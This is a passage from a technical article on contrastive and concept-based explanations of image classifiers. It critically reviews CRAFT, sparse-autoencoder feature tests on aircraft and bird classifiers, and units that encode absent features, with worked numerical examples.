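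A combination of units is a direction in the space of activations. Imagine a last hidden layer with two units. Each point of "long ears" raises the first unit by 2 and the second by 1, while each point of "long legs" raises the first by 1 and the second by 2. A dog with 3 points for ears and 2 for legs then produces activations of 8 and 7. Suppose the logits are

beagle = 3(first unit) + 2(second unit) = 24 + 14 = 38

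foxhound = 2(first unit) + 3(second unit) = 16 + 21 = 37

The margin is 1. If we divide it between the units, the first contributes 8 and the second −7. If we divide it between the concepts, the ears contribute 3 and the legs −2. Both divisions are correct, but each unit responds to both the ears and the legs, so only the second division shows that the ears favour "beagle" and the legs favour "foxhound".

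Here we knew the two directions in advance. In a real network someone has to find them.

### Ten concepts from photographs of one class

Visser and colleagues find the concepts with a procedure from *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022). It starts with photographs that the network labels "beagle", including any it labels wrongly, because the aim is to explain the network rather than the breed. The procedure cuts these photographs into crops, runs each crop through the network and records the activations in a chosen layer. The result is a table $A$ with one row for each of the $n$ crops and one column for each of the layer's $p$ units.

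Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates this table as the product of two much smaller ones:

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\ W \ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert A - UW^{\top}\rVert_F^2$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept direction, and each row of $U$ lists how much of every concept a crop contains. The double bars denote the size of the error, summed over the whole table. Visser and colleagues use ten concepts per class, so ten coefficients replace the 2,048 units of the last hidden layer. The crops with the highest coefficients for a concept show what it looks like. For a new photograph, a program keeps the directions fixed and finds the non-negative coefficients that best reproduce the photograph's activations.

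Since no entry of $U$ or $W$ can be negative, the factorisation builds each activation by adding patterns and can't use one pattern to cancel another. This encourages concepts that resemble parts, such as the engine and the blade of a chainsaw. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) compared the factorisation with two alternatives in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*. Clustering assigns each crop to a single concept, so it can't describe a crop that contains two. Principal component analysis reproduces the activations slightly better than the factorisation, but its directions changed much more when they took different samples of the photographs.

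CRAFT scores each concept by randomly varying the strengths of the concepts and measuring how much of the resulting variation in the output involves that concept. These scores, called total Sobol indices, include effects that a concept has only in combination with others. But they can't be negative, so they don't show whether a concept raises or lowers a class's score.

Fel and colleagues also tested whether CRAFT helps people predict a classifier's answers. Participants studied photographs with the classifier's predictions and an explanation, then predicted its answers on new photographs without an explanation. For huskies and wolves, accuracy in the last session was 95.5% among people who had seen CRAFT explanations and 62.9% among those who had seen none. For kit foxes and red foxes, it was 49.4% with CRAFT and 58.8% without. None of the other methods tested helped much with the foxes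 either. A list of what matters for "red fox" may be little use if most of it also matters for "kit fox". A contrastive score should address this problem, but Visser and colleagues did not test theirs with people, so nobody knows yet whether it does.

### Dividing the margin among the concepts

Contrastive concept importance, the method of Visser and colleagues, replaces the single logit with the margin. It first rebuilds the photograph's activations from its concept coefficients $u$, as $uW^{\top}$. It then feeds the rebuilt activations into the rest of the network and takes the margin:

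$$\hat M(u) = z_P(uW^{\top}) - z_Q(uW^{\top})$$

Finally, it applies integrated gradients to the coefficients, with a baseline of zero for every concept:

$$\mathrm{CCI}_i = u_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \hat M(\alpha u)}{\partial u_i}\, d\alpha$$

A positive score means that concept $i$ favours the target class, and a negative one that it favours the comparison class.

In the last hidden layer the integral is unnecessary. Each logit there is a weighted sum of the activations, so the derivative is the same all along the path. If $v_k$ is the list of weights for class $k$ and $w_i$ is the direction of concept $i$, the score is

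$$\mathrm{CCI}_i = u_i \; w_i \cdot (v_P - v_Q)$$

A concept's score is its coefficient multiplied by a number that is fixed for that concept and pair of classes. For the imaginary dog, this number is 1 for ears and −1 for legs, so the scores are 3 and −2.

Visser and colleagues don't mention two consequences of this. First, coefficients can't be negative, so a concept favours the same breed in every photograph that contains it, and only the strength varies. Second, the ten fixed numbers and a constant form a single decision rule for the rebuilt activations of every photograph. The rule multiplies each coefficient by its number, adds the results and the constant, and chooses "beagle" if the total is positive. It holds for the network itself only as far as the rebuilt activations resemble the real ones.

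As with the toy cars, the scores depend on the baseline. A baseline of zero means that none of the ten concepts is present, which is probably never true of a photograph of a dog. We could instead use an average beagle, which scores 4 for ears and −1 for legs. The imaginary dog's ears are shorter than average, so its ear score changes from 3 to −1, and its leg score changes from −2 to −1. The average-beagle baseline is probably more useful to someone who wonders why this particular beagle was a close call.

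### Concept 2 and concept 9

Visser and colleagues compared the contrastive scores of the ten beagle concepts with their ordinary CRAFT scores. Concept 9 is important for recognising beagles in general but matters much less for the choice between beagle and foxhound. Concept 2 matters more for this choice than in general, and its contrastive score is strongly negative, so it favours "foxhound".

A concept learned from beagles can favour another breed, because the factorisation finds patterns that recur in photographs labelled "beagle", whichever logit they raise. The long legs in the example would be among these concepts if enough beagles had them. Someone who saw only the ordinary scores might take every important concept in the list as evidence for "beagle".

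Visser and colleagues identify the two concepts by number and show sample crops, but they don't name the concepts or test whether a name fits. So we know that something in beagle photographs favours "foxhound", but not whether it is a leg, a coat pattern or a field in the background.

To see how a concept acts, they split its score into two parts. $P_i$ is its effect on the target logit, and $Q_i$ is its effect on the comparison logit with the sign reversed, so that $\mathrm{CCI}_i = P_i + Q_i$. For the imaginary dog, the split is

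| Concept | Coefficient | $P_i$ (beagle) | $Q_i$ (foxhound, sign reversed) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long ears | 3 | 24 | −21 | 3 |
| Long legs | 2 | 14 | −16 | −2 |
| Total | | 38 | −37 | 1 |

Several of the learned concepts raise the beagle and foxhound scores by similar amounts, so most of their effect on the margin between the two cancels. Visser and colleagues interpret these concepts as evidence for hounds, or for dogs in general.

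They then kept the same ten concepts and changed the comparison class to the Rhodesian ridgeback, a dog that the network confuses with beagles less often. Concept 9 still raises both logits, but it now clearly raises the beagle logit more. Several other concepts raise the beagle logit but barely raise the ridgeback logit or slightly lower it. The network therefore has more concepts that separate this pair, which may be why it makes fewer mistakes on it.

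Unlike the score, the split can change even if the network's predictions stay the same. Subtracting the foxhound logit from all 1,000 logits leaves every probability unchanged, but it turns the ears' $P_i$ and $Q_i$ into 3 and 0, so evidence that seemed to support both breeds now seems to support only one. The problem may be small in practice, because training often penalizes large weights, which tends to shrink anything that all the logits share. Measuring each logit against the average of all the logits would remove the problem.

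This objection doesn't affect the comparison between the two pairs. $P_i$ is the same whether the alternative is a foxhound or a ridgeback, so any change in a concept's score comes from the difference between its effects on the foxhound and ridgeback logits. Subtracting the same amount from every logit doesn't change that difference. We can therefore conclude that these concepts support "foxhound" more than "ridgeback".

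### Two ways to remove a concept

Visser and colleagues check the scores by removing concepts in order of importance and tracking the margin. One version sets a concept's coefficient to zero and rebuilds the activations from the rest. The other leaves the original activations in place and subtracts their projection onto the concept direction:

$$a' = a - (a \cdot \hat w_i)\,\hat w_i$$

Here $\hat w_i$ is the concept direction scaled to length one. This second version avoids the errors that come with rebuilding.

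For the beagle and the foxhound, removing concepts in order of their contrastive scores moves the margin in the direction the scores predict, while removing them in CRAFT's ordinary order does not. Visser and colleagues then repeated the second version on 202 pairs of classes, removing two concepts at a time. They report the deletion lift, which is how far the margin moves in the predicted direction minus how far it moves when the two concepts are selected another way. The lift is positive against a random choice. It is also positive against the ordinary ranking, especially for concepts that favour the comparison class.

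The first version of the test could hardly have failed, because setting a coefficient to zero in this layer changes the rebuilt margin by exactly the concept's score. The test therefore repeats the calculation that produced the score. Fel and colleagues (2023) prove more generally that when the concepts come from the last hidden layer, integrated gradients gives the best possible deletion curve for a single logit. The same reasoning applies to a margin. Visser and colleagues cite this result as a reason to choose integrated gradients. It is a good reason, but the result also means that a good deletion curve in this layer isn't independent evidence for the scores.

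The second version is only a little harder to pass. Removing one concept by projection changes the margin by $-(a \cdot \hat w_i)\,\hat w_i \cdot (v_P - v_Q)$. Activations and concept directions contain no negative numbers, so $a \cdot \hat w_i$ can't be negative, and the margin must either move the way the score predicts or not change. With two concepts, it can move the wrong way only if their directions overlap in certain ways. The test adds some assurance that the ranking still works when the part of the activations that the concepts miss is left in.

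The larger lift for concepts that favour the comparison class is also unsurprising. The ordinary ranking puts the concepts that matter most to "beagle" first, and removing those will seldom push the network further towards "beagle". A ranking by signed effect on the beagle logit alone would have been a fairer comparison. It would also have been useful to take images of beagles that the network misclassifies as foxhounds, remove concept 2 and count how many it then classifies correctly.

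When concept directions overlap, projecting out one concept can also remove part of another. In the imaginary dog, two points of legs produce activations of 2 and 4, so removing the ears should leave those activations and a margin of −2. Projection also removes some of the legs, leaving activations of −1.2 and 2.4 and a margin of −3.6, even though the real network can't produce a negative activation.

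Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, explain that a network encodes a concept along one direction in its activations, but measuring how much of the concept is present may take a different direction, one unaffected by other concepts. In the example, ears are encoded as (2, 1), but the direction that measures them without picking up legs is (2, −1) divided by 3. Applied to the activations 8 and 7, it gives (16 − 7)/3 = 3, the right number of points. Subtracting three times (2, 1) then removes only the ears. The paper's method learns both directions for every concept, and its concepts often score better for interpretability than those from non-negative matrix factorisation.

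### Evidence for dogs in general

The last test asks whether the top concepts for a pair are specific to it. Visser and colleagues chose 12 target classes from different parts of ImageNet, whose classes form a tree: a beagle is a dog, a dog is a carnivore, and so on. For each target they compared a series of classes ever further away in the tree. Each time, they changed the two concepts with the strongest contrastive scores and measured two effects. One was the change in the margin between the two classes. The other was the change in a broader contrast, such as dogs against everything else, which they computed as

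$$\log \sum_{k \in G} e^{z_k} - \log \sum_{k \notin G} e^{z_k}$$

where $G$ is the group. This is the log-odds that the network gives to the photograph showing some kind of dog. Their specificity score divides the first change by the sum of both, ignoring signs. It is 0.5 when the two changes are equal and lower when the group contrast changes more.

For the beagle and the foxhound, specificity is low against close groups such as dogs and carnivores. The concepts that best separate the two breeds also provide much of the network's evidence that the image shows a dog. Specificity is higher for more distant comparison classes and for broader groups. The rank correlation that measures this pattern is also positive for the other targets.

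Much of this pattern, which Visser and colleagues count as support for the method, would appear whichever concepts the method chose. If a concept adds 8 to the beagle logit, 7 to every other dog's and nothing to a teapot's, removing it changes the margin between beagle and foxhound by 1, the margin between beagle and teapot by 8, and the log-odds of "dog" by between 7 and 8. The same concept therefore has a specificity of about 0.12 for beagle against foxhound and just over 0.5 for beagle against teapot. The low score for the similar pair is more informative, because it shows that a concept can top the list for beagle against foxhound and still mostly separate dogs from other things.

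### What ten beagle concepts leave out

Ten directions can't reproduce 2,048 activations exactly. Visser and colleagues call the reconstruction lossy and advise against relying on the exact size of the scores, but they don't say how large the error is. In the 2023 comparison by Fel and colleagues, the relative error for a ResNet-50's last hidden layer was 0.57, where 0 would be perfect. Most of that error comes from using so few directions, since it was still 0.54 with principal component analysis, which gives the smallest possible error for a given number of directions.

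Even a small error can matter when the classes are similar. Suppose the imaginary network has a third unit, which has an activation of 1 and lowers the margin by 5. If the two concepts don't capture this unit, the error is only about 9% of the size of the activations. But the true margin is now −4, so the network answers "foxhound", while the scores still add up to 1, which would mean "beagle". The factorisation favours patterns that account for a lot of activation, and the difference between two hounds may account for very little. The most useful missing figure is how often the rebuilt activations lead to the same choice between the two breeds as the original ones.

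The concepts also come from one class. A beagle basis doesn't include features found only in foxhounds, so the absence of such a feature can't count in favour of "beagle". The method also works with concepts from the comparison class or from a shared set, for which Visser and colleagues suggest using sparse autoencoders. But Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found that the usual measures of interpretability for sparse autoencoder features don't correlate with one another.

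The arithmetic is exact in the last hidden layer, but by then the network may have merged patterns that a person would keep apart. To separate them, CRAFT takes the crops in which a concept is strongest and factorises their activations again, this time in an earlier layer. About three quarters of participants shown a crop thought it fitted the resulting sub-concept better than the original concept. But the logits are not weighted sums of an earlier layer's activations, so a concept found there could favour "beagle" in one photograph and "foxhound" in the next. Visser and colleagues tested only the last hidden layer of one ResNet-50.

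### Sets of concepts instead of a ranking

A ranking doesn't show which concepts could be removed without changing the network's choice. Suppose three concepts add 5, 4 and 4 to the margin and a constant subtracts 6, giving a margin of 7. Removing any one concept leaves the margin positive, but removing any two makes it negative. The choice therefore depends on having at least two of the three concepts, which is hard to see from the scores alone.

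Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) search for such sets directly in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts, meaning one with no superfluous members, that preserves the prediction when everything else is erased. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction. In the example, every pair of concepts is an explanation of both kinds. "Contrastive" has a looser meaning here than in the rest of this section, because a change to any other class counts.

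These concepts have names from the start because they are directions taken from CLIP's representations of written captions. A linear map translates between CLIP's activations and the classifier's. One sufficient set of concepts for "ship" contains only "harbour", which suggests that the classifier relies on the setting. Less plausibly, "fairy" and "coal" are each sufficient for a class of farmland in satellite images. Names taken from captions therefore need testing as much as names that people give to sets of image crops.

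A single photograph can have hundreds or thousands of these explanations. For most of the behaviours Canizales and colleagues studied, though, ten or fewer covered every photograph, and sets of one or two concepts covered more photographs than larger sets. The reconstruction problem also affected one of their three erasure methods, which rebuilds the activations from a few concepts. With VGG-19, the rebuilding often changed the prediction before they had erased anything, so they dropped the method for that network.

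*Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* also produces sets, but by comparing two photographs. For a photograph of a teapot, it finds the most similar photograph of a vase and lists the units that are relevant to one but not the other. The list typically has about 17 entries, even when limited to the most relevant units. The method discards any unit that is relevant to both photographs, even if it affects the two logits differently, so it could miss a concept like the foxhound-favouring one in the beagle basis.

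Canizales and colleagues make their search feasible by assuming that once the remaining concepts reproduce the original prediction, restoring an erased concept never changes it. They report evidence for this on their own classifiers, which separate broad classes such as cars, cats and ships. The assumption is less likely to hold for similar breeds. Suppose three concepts contribute 3, 2 and −4 to the margin between beagle and foxhound, so the network predicts "beagle" by 1 point. With only the first concept present, the prediction is still "beagle", but restoring the third changes it to "foxhound". With negative contributions like this, a search for the smallest sets of concepts that separate the two breeds would have to check many more combinations.

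## Aircraft families: blurring a region compared with switching off a feature

Ten concepts learned from beagles leave out much of what a network uses. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of features, usually from photographs of every class. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on a network that distinguishes 70 families of aircraft, then picked eight features that looked like aircraft parts and tested them in two ways. Blurring the region where a feature was most active changed the network's answer in 22% of cases, but switching off the feature itself never changed it. The network's answers clearly depend on those regions, but the eight features account for very little of the effect.

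### One unit, several patterns

In 2017, Olah and colleagues showed a neuron that responds to two kinds of animal face and to car bodies, an example that *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) quotes. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. One explanation is superposition, in which a network that has to represent more patterns than it has neurons gives each pattern its own direction in the space of activations, and the directions overlap.

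Suppose a layer with two units has to represent landing gear along the direction (1, 0), propellers along (0, 1) and rows of windows along (0.6, 0.8). A photograph with windows at strength 5 and neither of the other features produces activations of 3 and 4. The first unit therefore responds to both landing gear and windows, and the second to both propellers and windows.

A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo this by using one number for each pattern. It can rebuild the activations 3 and 4 exactly from 5 points of windows, or from 3 points of landing gear and 4 of propellers. Training penalises the total, which is 5 for the windows and 7 for the other two, so it favours the windows. If the photograph actually contained 3 points of landing gear and 4 of propellers, that result would be wrong. The method relies on most patterns being absent from most patches of an image.

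There is some evidence that sparse autoencoders find groupings that single units miss. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, searched DINOv2 for features that activate on nearly all the ImageNet classes under one heading, such as whales or woodwind instruments, and on no other classes. They found 479 among 491,520 autoencoder features (only about one in a thousand), compared with 6 among the same number of random directions and none among the model's 61,440 original units.

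### Eight features out of 8,192

Sharma's classifier is a ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. Sharma trained it further on FGVC-Aircraft, a collection of 10,000 photographs, after cropping each one to the aircraft. Sharma held back a tenth of the photographs for testing, and the classifier identifies the correct family in 92.2% of them.

The last feature stage has 768 feature maps, each a 7 by 7 grid, so every photograph yields 49 lists of 768 activations. Sharma subtracted the average list and trained the autoencoder to convert each list $a$ into 8,192 feature activations $s$ and back again:

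$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,s + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first formula is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}(\hat a, a) + 0.01\,\mathrm{mean}(|s|)$$

where the first term is the average squared error of the rebuilt activations and the second is the penalty on feature activations. Unlike the factorisation behind the beagle concepts, this allows directions with negative entries and learns over ten times as many features as the layer has units.

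The rebuilt activations explain 99.78% of the variance in the test activations. This match is unusually close and may have required less sparsity, but Sharma doesn't report how many features are active on a typical patch.

To choose features for testing, Sharma found the 50 test patches that most activated each feature, ranked the features by their average activation on those patches, and inspected the top 100. Sharma chose the final eight because they seemed visually interpretable and covered a range of parts, not for their effect on the classifier.

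The features' names are approximate. One feature responds mostly to rear landing gear but sometimes to engines, and all of its top 50 patches show Boeing 737s. Another responds to a landing gear strut and to parts of the fuselage, but only on the Dash 8. We can't tell from the top patches whether a feature like the first detects landing gear of a certain shape or detects the Boeing 737 and happens to respond most strongly at the landing gear.

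Other studies test feature names more strictly. Chiaburu and colleagues give a language model captions of image patches and a feature's activation on each patch, and have it name the feature. A language model then uses the name to predict the feature's activations on other images. They score the name by the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) reconstructs images after raising or lowering one feature, and reports that the visible change provides information missing from the examples that activate the feature most.

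### Two tests on the same photographs

For the blur test, Sharma blurred either the patch where the feature was most active or the 3 by 3 block of patches around it. As a control, Sharma blurred a random patch or block in the same photograph. For the suppression test, Sharma encoded the activations, set one feature to zero, decoded the result and passed it to the rest of the network. Sharma measured the effect against the autoencoder's unedited reconstruction, so that reconstruction errors would not count as part of the effect. The control for this test was switching off a random feature.

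The margin here compares the true family with whichever other family scores highest. The table gives the average fall in the margin over each feature's 50 patches when the 3 by 3 block is blurred and when the feature is suppressed at all 49 positions.

| Main pattern | Most common family in top 50 patches | Region blurred | Random region blurred | Answers changed by region blur | Feature switched off |
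|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flap track fairings (pods under the wing) | A330, 36% | 6.294 | 1.355 | 54% | 0.000 |
| Cockpits of old warplanes | DHC-1, 78% | 4.795 | 1.167 | 38% | 0.033 |
| Rear landing gear | Boeing 737, 100% | 5.693 | 1.016 | 4% | 0.114 |
| Landing gear strut and nearby parts | Dash 8, 100% | 5.401 | 1.036 | 24% | 0.160 |
| Windows of business jets | Gulfstream, 90% | 5.088 | 1.297 | 16% | 0.043 |
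| Struts between biplane wings | DH-82, 98% | 3.371 | 0.907 | 6% | 0.186 |
| Areas near wing and engine | Boeing 747, 100% | 4.622 | 0.867 | 22% | 0.352 |
| Windows of airliners | Boeing 737, 78% | 4.009 | 1.203 | 12% | 0.016 |
| Average | | 4.909 | 1.106 | 22% | 0.113 |

Blurring a random block changed 4.5% of the answers. Switching off a feature changed none, and switching off a random feature lowered the margin by only 0.001.

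A fall of 4.909 in the margin divides the odds of the true family over a given rival by about 135, while a fall of 0.113 divides them by 1.12.

The margins are more informative than the fact that no answers changed. Blurring the 737's landing gear region lowered the margin by 5.693 but changed only 4% of the answers, so the network must have been very confident about most of those photographs. A fall of 0.113 could change an answer only if the margin was already below about 0.113. Photographs that strongly activate a feature found only on 737s are probably easy to classify.

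The 50 patches are also not independent tests. The test set has about 1,000 photographs, or 14 per family on average, so if nearly all of a feature's top patches come from one family, several of them probably come from the same photograph.

### How much of the blur's effect goes through the feature?

Blurring changes the photograph before the network processes it, so it can alter all 8,192 features at every position, whereas suppression alters one feature near the end of the network. After this layer, the network only averages the 49 positions, rescales the result and computes weighted sums. If switching a feature off at every position lowers the margin by 0.113 points, the blur can't have lowered it by much more than that through the same feature. On average, the selected feature therefore accounts for only about 2% of the 4.909-point drop caused by blurring.

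Features with larger blur effects also don't tend to have larger suppression effects. The rank correlation between the two effects is about −0.4, which is not reliably different from zero for eight features. The fairings have the largest blur effect but no suppression effect, and the biplane struts have the smallest blur effect but the second largest suppression effect. If blurring worked mainly by removing the selected feature, the two effects should tend to be large for the same features.

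The features are also less local than their names suggest. Switching them off only at the position where they are most active lowers the true family's logit by 0.007 on average, while switching them off everywhere lowers it by 0.098, or 14 times as much. The network averages the positions, so the effect should be roughly proportional to the activation removed. Since no position has a higher activation than the peak, the features must be active at 14 or more of the 49 positions on average. The ratio is about 24 for the Boeing 747 feature, which suggests it is active over roughly half the grid.

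### Spread by the network or split by the autoencoder?

Sharma's explanation is that the network relies on many cues together, so removing one leaves most of the evidence in place. This is numerically plausible, since 43 features that each contributed 0.113 would add up to 4.9. Sharma suggests removing groups of related features next, which would test the idea directly.

But the spread over many features may reflect the autoencoder more than the network. In this layer, the difference between two families' classifier weights gives a single direction that always carries nearly the whole choice between them. The choice looks spread out when we describe it with features that don't line up with that direction. An autoencoder with a stronger penalty or fewer features might concentrate the choice more.

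Autoencoders are also known to divide a concept among several features. In feature splitting, several narrow features replace a broad one. In feature absorption, as *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) explains, a general feature stops activating on some of its own cases because a more specific feature already covers them, and activating both would increase the penalty. Sharma's list is consistent with splitting: it has two landing gear features, each with top patches from only one family, and two window features, one for business jets and one for airliners. If other features also represent part of the 737's landing gear, switching off one feature will understate how much the landing gear matters.

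Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, identify one cause. The usual training objective treats each patch separately, so it does not encourage neighbouring patches of one wing to use the same feature. When they added a term that rewards agreement between neighbours, their autoencoders recovered known concepts better in 288 of 300 settings with artificial data. Sharma's autoencoder was trained without such a term.

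Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, measured how well features match the labelled attributes of birds in the CUB photographs. Sets of up to three features consistently matched an attribute better than the best single feature. One feature might respond to stripes and another to bellies, for example, with neither alone matching "striped belly". They also used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird, such as a plain breast to a spotted one, and checked whether the matching features switched on or off correctly. In one common type of autoencoder, larger feature sets matched the labels better but responded to the edits much less reliably. Results for another type stayed fairly steady. Sharma's 8,192 features are twice as many as the largest set in that study, although Klotz and colleagues trained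 theirs on whole images instead of patches.

There is also evidence against splitting as a complete explanation. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained five autoencoders on the same layer from different random starting points and paired each feature with its closest counterpart in another autoencoder. Li then switched off each of the two separately and compared the changes in the vision model's output. If $\delta$ is the change from one feature and $\delta'$ the change from its counterpart, the error is

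$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

summed over 500 images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, which means that the two changes differ by no more than half the size of the original one. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the number of features. Almost none passed in the controls.

Combining several features rarely succeeded where a single counterpart failed, so few of the failures seem to come from one autoencoder splitting a feature that the other kept whole. In the setting with the most matches, 1,790 of 2,560 pairs passed with a single counterpart, and 1,852 passed with the best weighted combination of all the other autoencoder's features. Many features therefore seem specific to one training run, with no equivalent in another, even as a combination of features. Sharma trained only one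 autoencoder, so some of the eight features may be specific to that run.

### What the blur removes, and what the selection misses

The blur results also have problems. A 3 by 3 block covers up to 18% of the picture, and may contain an engine, part of a wing and several windows as well as the landing gear. Blurring also makes the photograph look unnatural, although the random blocks partly control for this, and blurring them caused a drop of only 1.106 points.

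However, a random block is a weak control. Even in a cropped photograph, many patches show sky or runway, while the selected blocks are on the aircraft. About half of the 49 positions are also at the edge of the grid, where part of the block falls outside it. The test therefore shows that the selected regions matter more than an average part of the picture, but not that they matter more than the rest of the aircraft. A fairer control would blur an equally large part of the same aircraft where the feature is inactive.

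The control for suppression is weak too. A feature chosen at random from the 8,192 is probably inactive on a given photograph, and switching off an inactive feature does nothing. Choosing at random from the active features would have shown whether the eight are unusual.

Sharma's features may well be unusually unimportant, since Sharma chose them for how strongly they activate and how they look. *Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that the features that matter most for rebuilding activations need not matter most for prediction. CLIP identified 51.76% of the CUB birds correctly without any training on them. Strengthening all of each photograph's active features equally raised accuracy to 52.69%, and strengthening features selected with the help of similar, correctly labelled photographs raised it to 58.84%. This is limited evidence for the paper's claim,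 since most of the gain could come from the labels: a baseline given the same labels reached 58.32%.

*SALVE* (2025) takes the opposite approach to Sharma's selection. It suppresses a class's dominant feature and tracks the class's accuracy as the feature weakens. Some classes were much more sensitive than others, and this held across ten autoencoders with different random starting points, although each learned a different set of features. Sharma could have chosen features by effect with little extra work. For a given pair of families, the score formula from the beagle example approximates every feature's contribution to the margin, so one calculation would rank all 8,192. If the highest-ranked features also had small effects, the case for widely spread evidence would be much stronger.

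### A blue jay without its blue

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, report a much larger effect from changing single features. They trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on 100 million patch activations from layer 11 of a 12-layer CLIP model, using ImageNet photographs. To label birds, they trained a linear classifier on CLIP's final output. The classifier reached 79.9% accuracy on the 200 species in CUB.

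In their procedure, a person first selects part of a photograph, such as a blue jay's wing. The program lists the features that are most active there and shows other images that activate them. The person uses these images to guess what each feature represents, then changes a feature and checks whether the classifier's answer changes as expected. The program adds back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so setting feature $i$ to zero changes the activations only by subtracting $s_i$ times the feature's direction.

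They show four edits:

| Original answer | Suppressed feature | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | Blue feathers | Clark's nutcracker |
| Tropical kingbird | Yellow feathers | Gray kingbird |
| Canada warbler | Black necklace | Wilson's warbler |
| Purple finch | Red feathers | Field sparrow |

In each case the new species resembles the old one but lacks the suppressed property. Stevens and colleagues conclude that their features allow reliable and precise control over the classifier.

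Four successful examples aren't enough to support the word "reliable". The paper that presents them doesn't report how many edits were tried, how often the answer changed, or what happened when other features were suppressed. Sharma's average is a success rate over all of the top 50 patches for each of eight features, so it isn't directly comparable with four examples that were all successes.

The plausibility of the new answers is also less impressive than it looks, because a network that stops answering "tropical kingbird" is likely to choose another kingbird next, whatever caused the change. The useful control would be to suppress a different feature that is equally active on the same bird. If this also produced "Gray kingbird", we would learn little about yellow feathers from the edit.

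Even so, the results may differ for reasons besides selection. Stevens and colleagues chose features that seemed to separate a bird from similar species, while Sharma chose a variety of recognisable parts. Plumage colour covers much of a bird and may be the main difference between two species, whereas many airliners have a row of windows. A less accurate classifier with many more classes may also have smaller margins, so the same fall would change more answers.

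The size of the edit may also matter. Stevens and colleagues describe reducing or suppressing a feature but don't give the values they used. Their similar tool for labelling parts of a scene lets users push features below zero. If any of the bird edits also went below zero, they removed more of the feature than the photograph contained, whereas Sharma's edits always stopped at zero.

Differences between the models might also contribute. Olson and colleagues trained linear classifiers on autoencoder features instead of the original activations. ImageNet accuracy rose from 79.67% to 81.85% for CLIP but fell from 80.14% to 78.28% for a ResNet. They suggest that the ResNet's activations are less general because it was trained only on ImageNet. Sharma's network, which was trained on ImageNet and then on aircraft labels, may have the same problem. But a two-point change in overall accuracy is weak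 evidence about the effect of a single feature, and nobody has run both tests on the same model. Differences in selection are a simpler explanation, and repeating the bird edits on a random sample of photographs would show how much selection matters.

### The most active patch need not be the cause

In Sharma's experiment, blurring the most active patch lowered the feature's activation there by 0.310 on average, while blurring the surrounding block lowered it by 1.578. An activation can't fall below zero, so the average before blurring must have been at least 1.578, and blurring the patch itself removed at most a fifth of it. This suggests that much of what activates the feature lies outside the patch, as one would expect so late in a network, where each position can carry information from most of the aircraft.

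Han, Kim and Kwak studied this problem in a larger CLIP model in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025). They treated a feature's activation as the output to explain and used attribution to trace it back to patches of the photograph. One feature, which they named "despair", was most active on an empty patch of floor, and that patch alone might suggest a floor feature. They instead traced its activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and they report that the feature activates only when spilled pills and a frowning face appear together.

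They checked the attributions with an insertion test that started from a blank image. The feature's activation returned faster when they inserted patches in the order given by the attributions than when they followed the feature's own activation map. The best method was a version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to transformers. A mostly blank image is as unnatural as a blurred aircraft, but both rankings were tested under this same limitation.

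Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand. Few features before layer 9 were most active in patches that didn't match their causes, but about 14% were at layer 22, near the end of the network. Most features were therefore active roughly where their causes were, although the researchers acknowledge these judgements are subjective.

For the aircraft, the better test would be to trace each feature to the pixels that activate it and blur those pixels. If the landing gear feature depends partly on the shape of the tail, a blur centred on the wheels would leave the tail visible while removing other evidence the network uses to recognise a 737.

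## Irish setter or Sussex spaniel: units that respond to what is absent

A classifier can rely on the absence of a feature as well as on its presence. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, give the example of a network that labels a dog "Irish setter" partly because it doesn't detect a Sussex spaniel's snout. Standard explanation methods miss this kind of evidence, but two simple changes can reveal it. Hesse and colleagues show convincingly that networks can work this way, but they have less evidence that absent features decide many of a real network's answers.

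They call the phenomenon an encoded absence. Let $C$ be 1 if an image contains a certain concept and 0 if it doesn't, while the rest of the image $x$ stays the same. Unit $j$ encodes the absence of the concept, in the context of that image, if

$$f_j([x, C=1]) < f_j([x, C=0])$$

In other words, introducing the concept lowers the unit's activation. A unit that is merely inactive on spaniels doesn't qualify, because spaniels may have no effect on its activation.

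### A motion detector

To encode the absence of a concept, a unit needs a negative connection to a unit in the layer below that detects the concept. It also needs a source of positive input, such as a second concept or a constant, because otherwise it would stay at zero whether or not the first concept was present.

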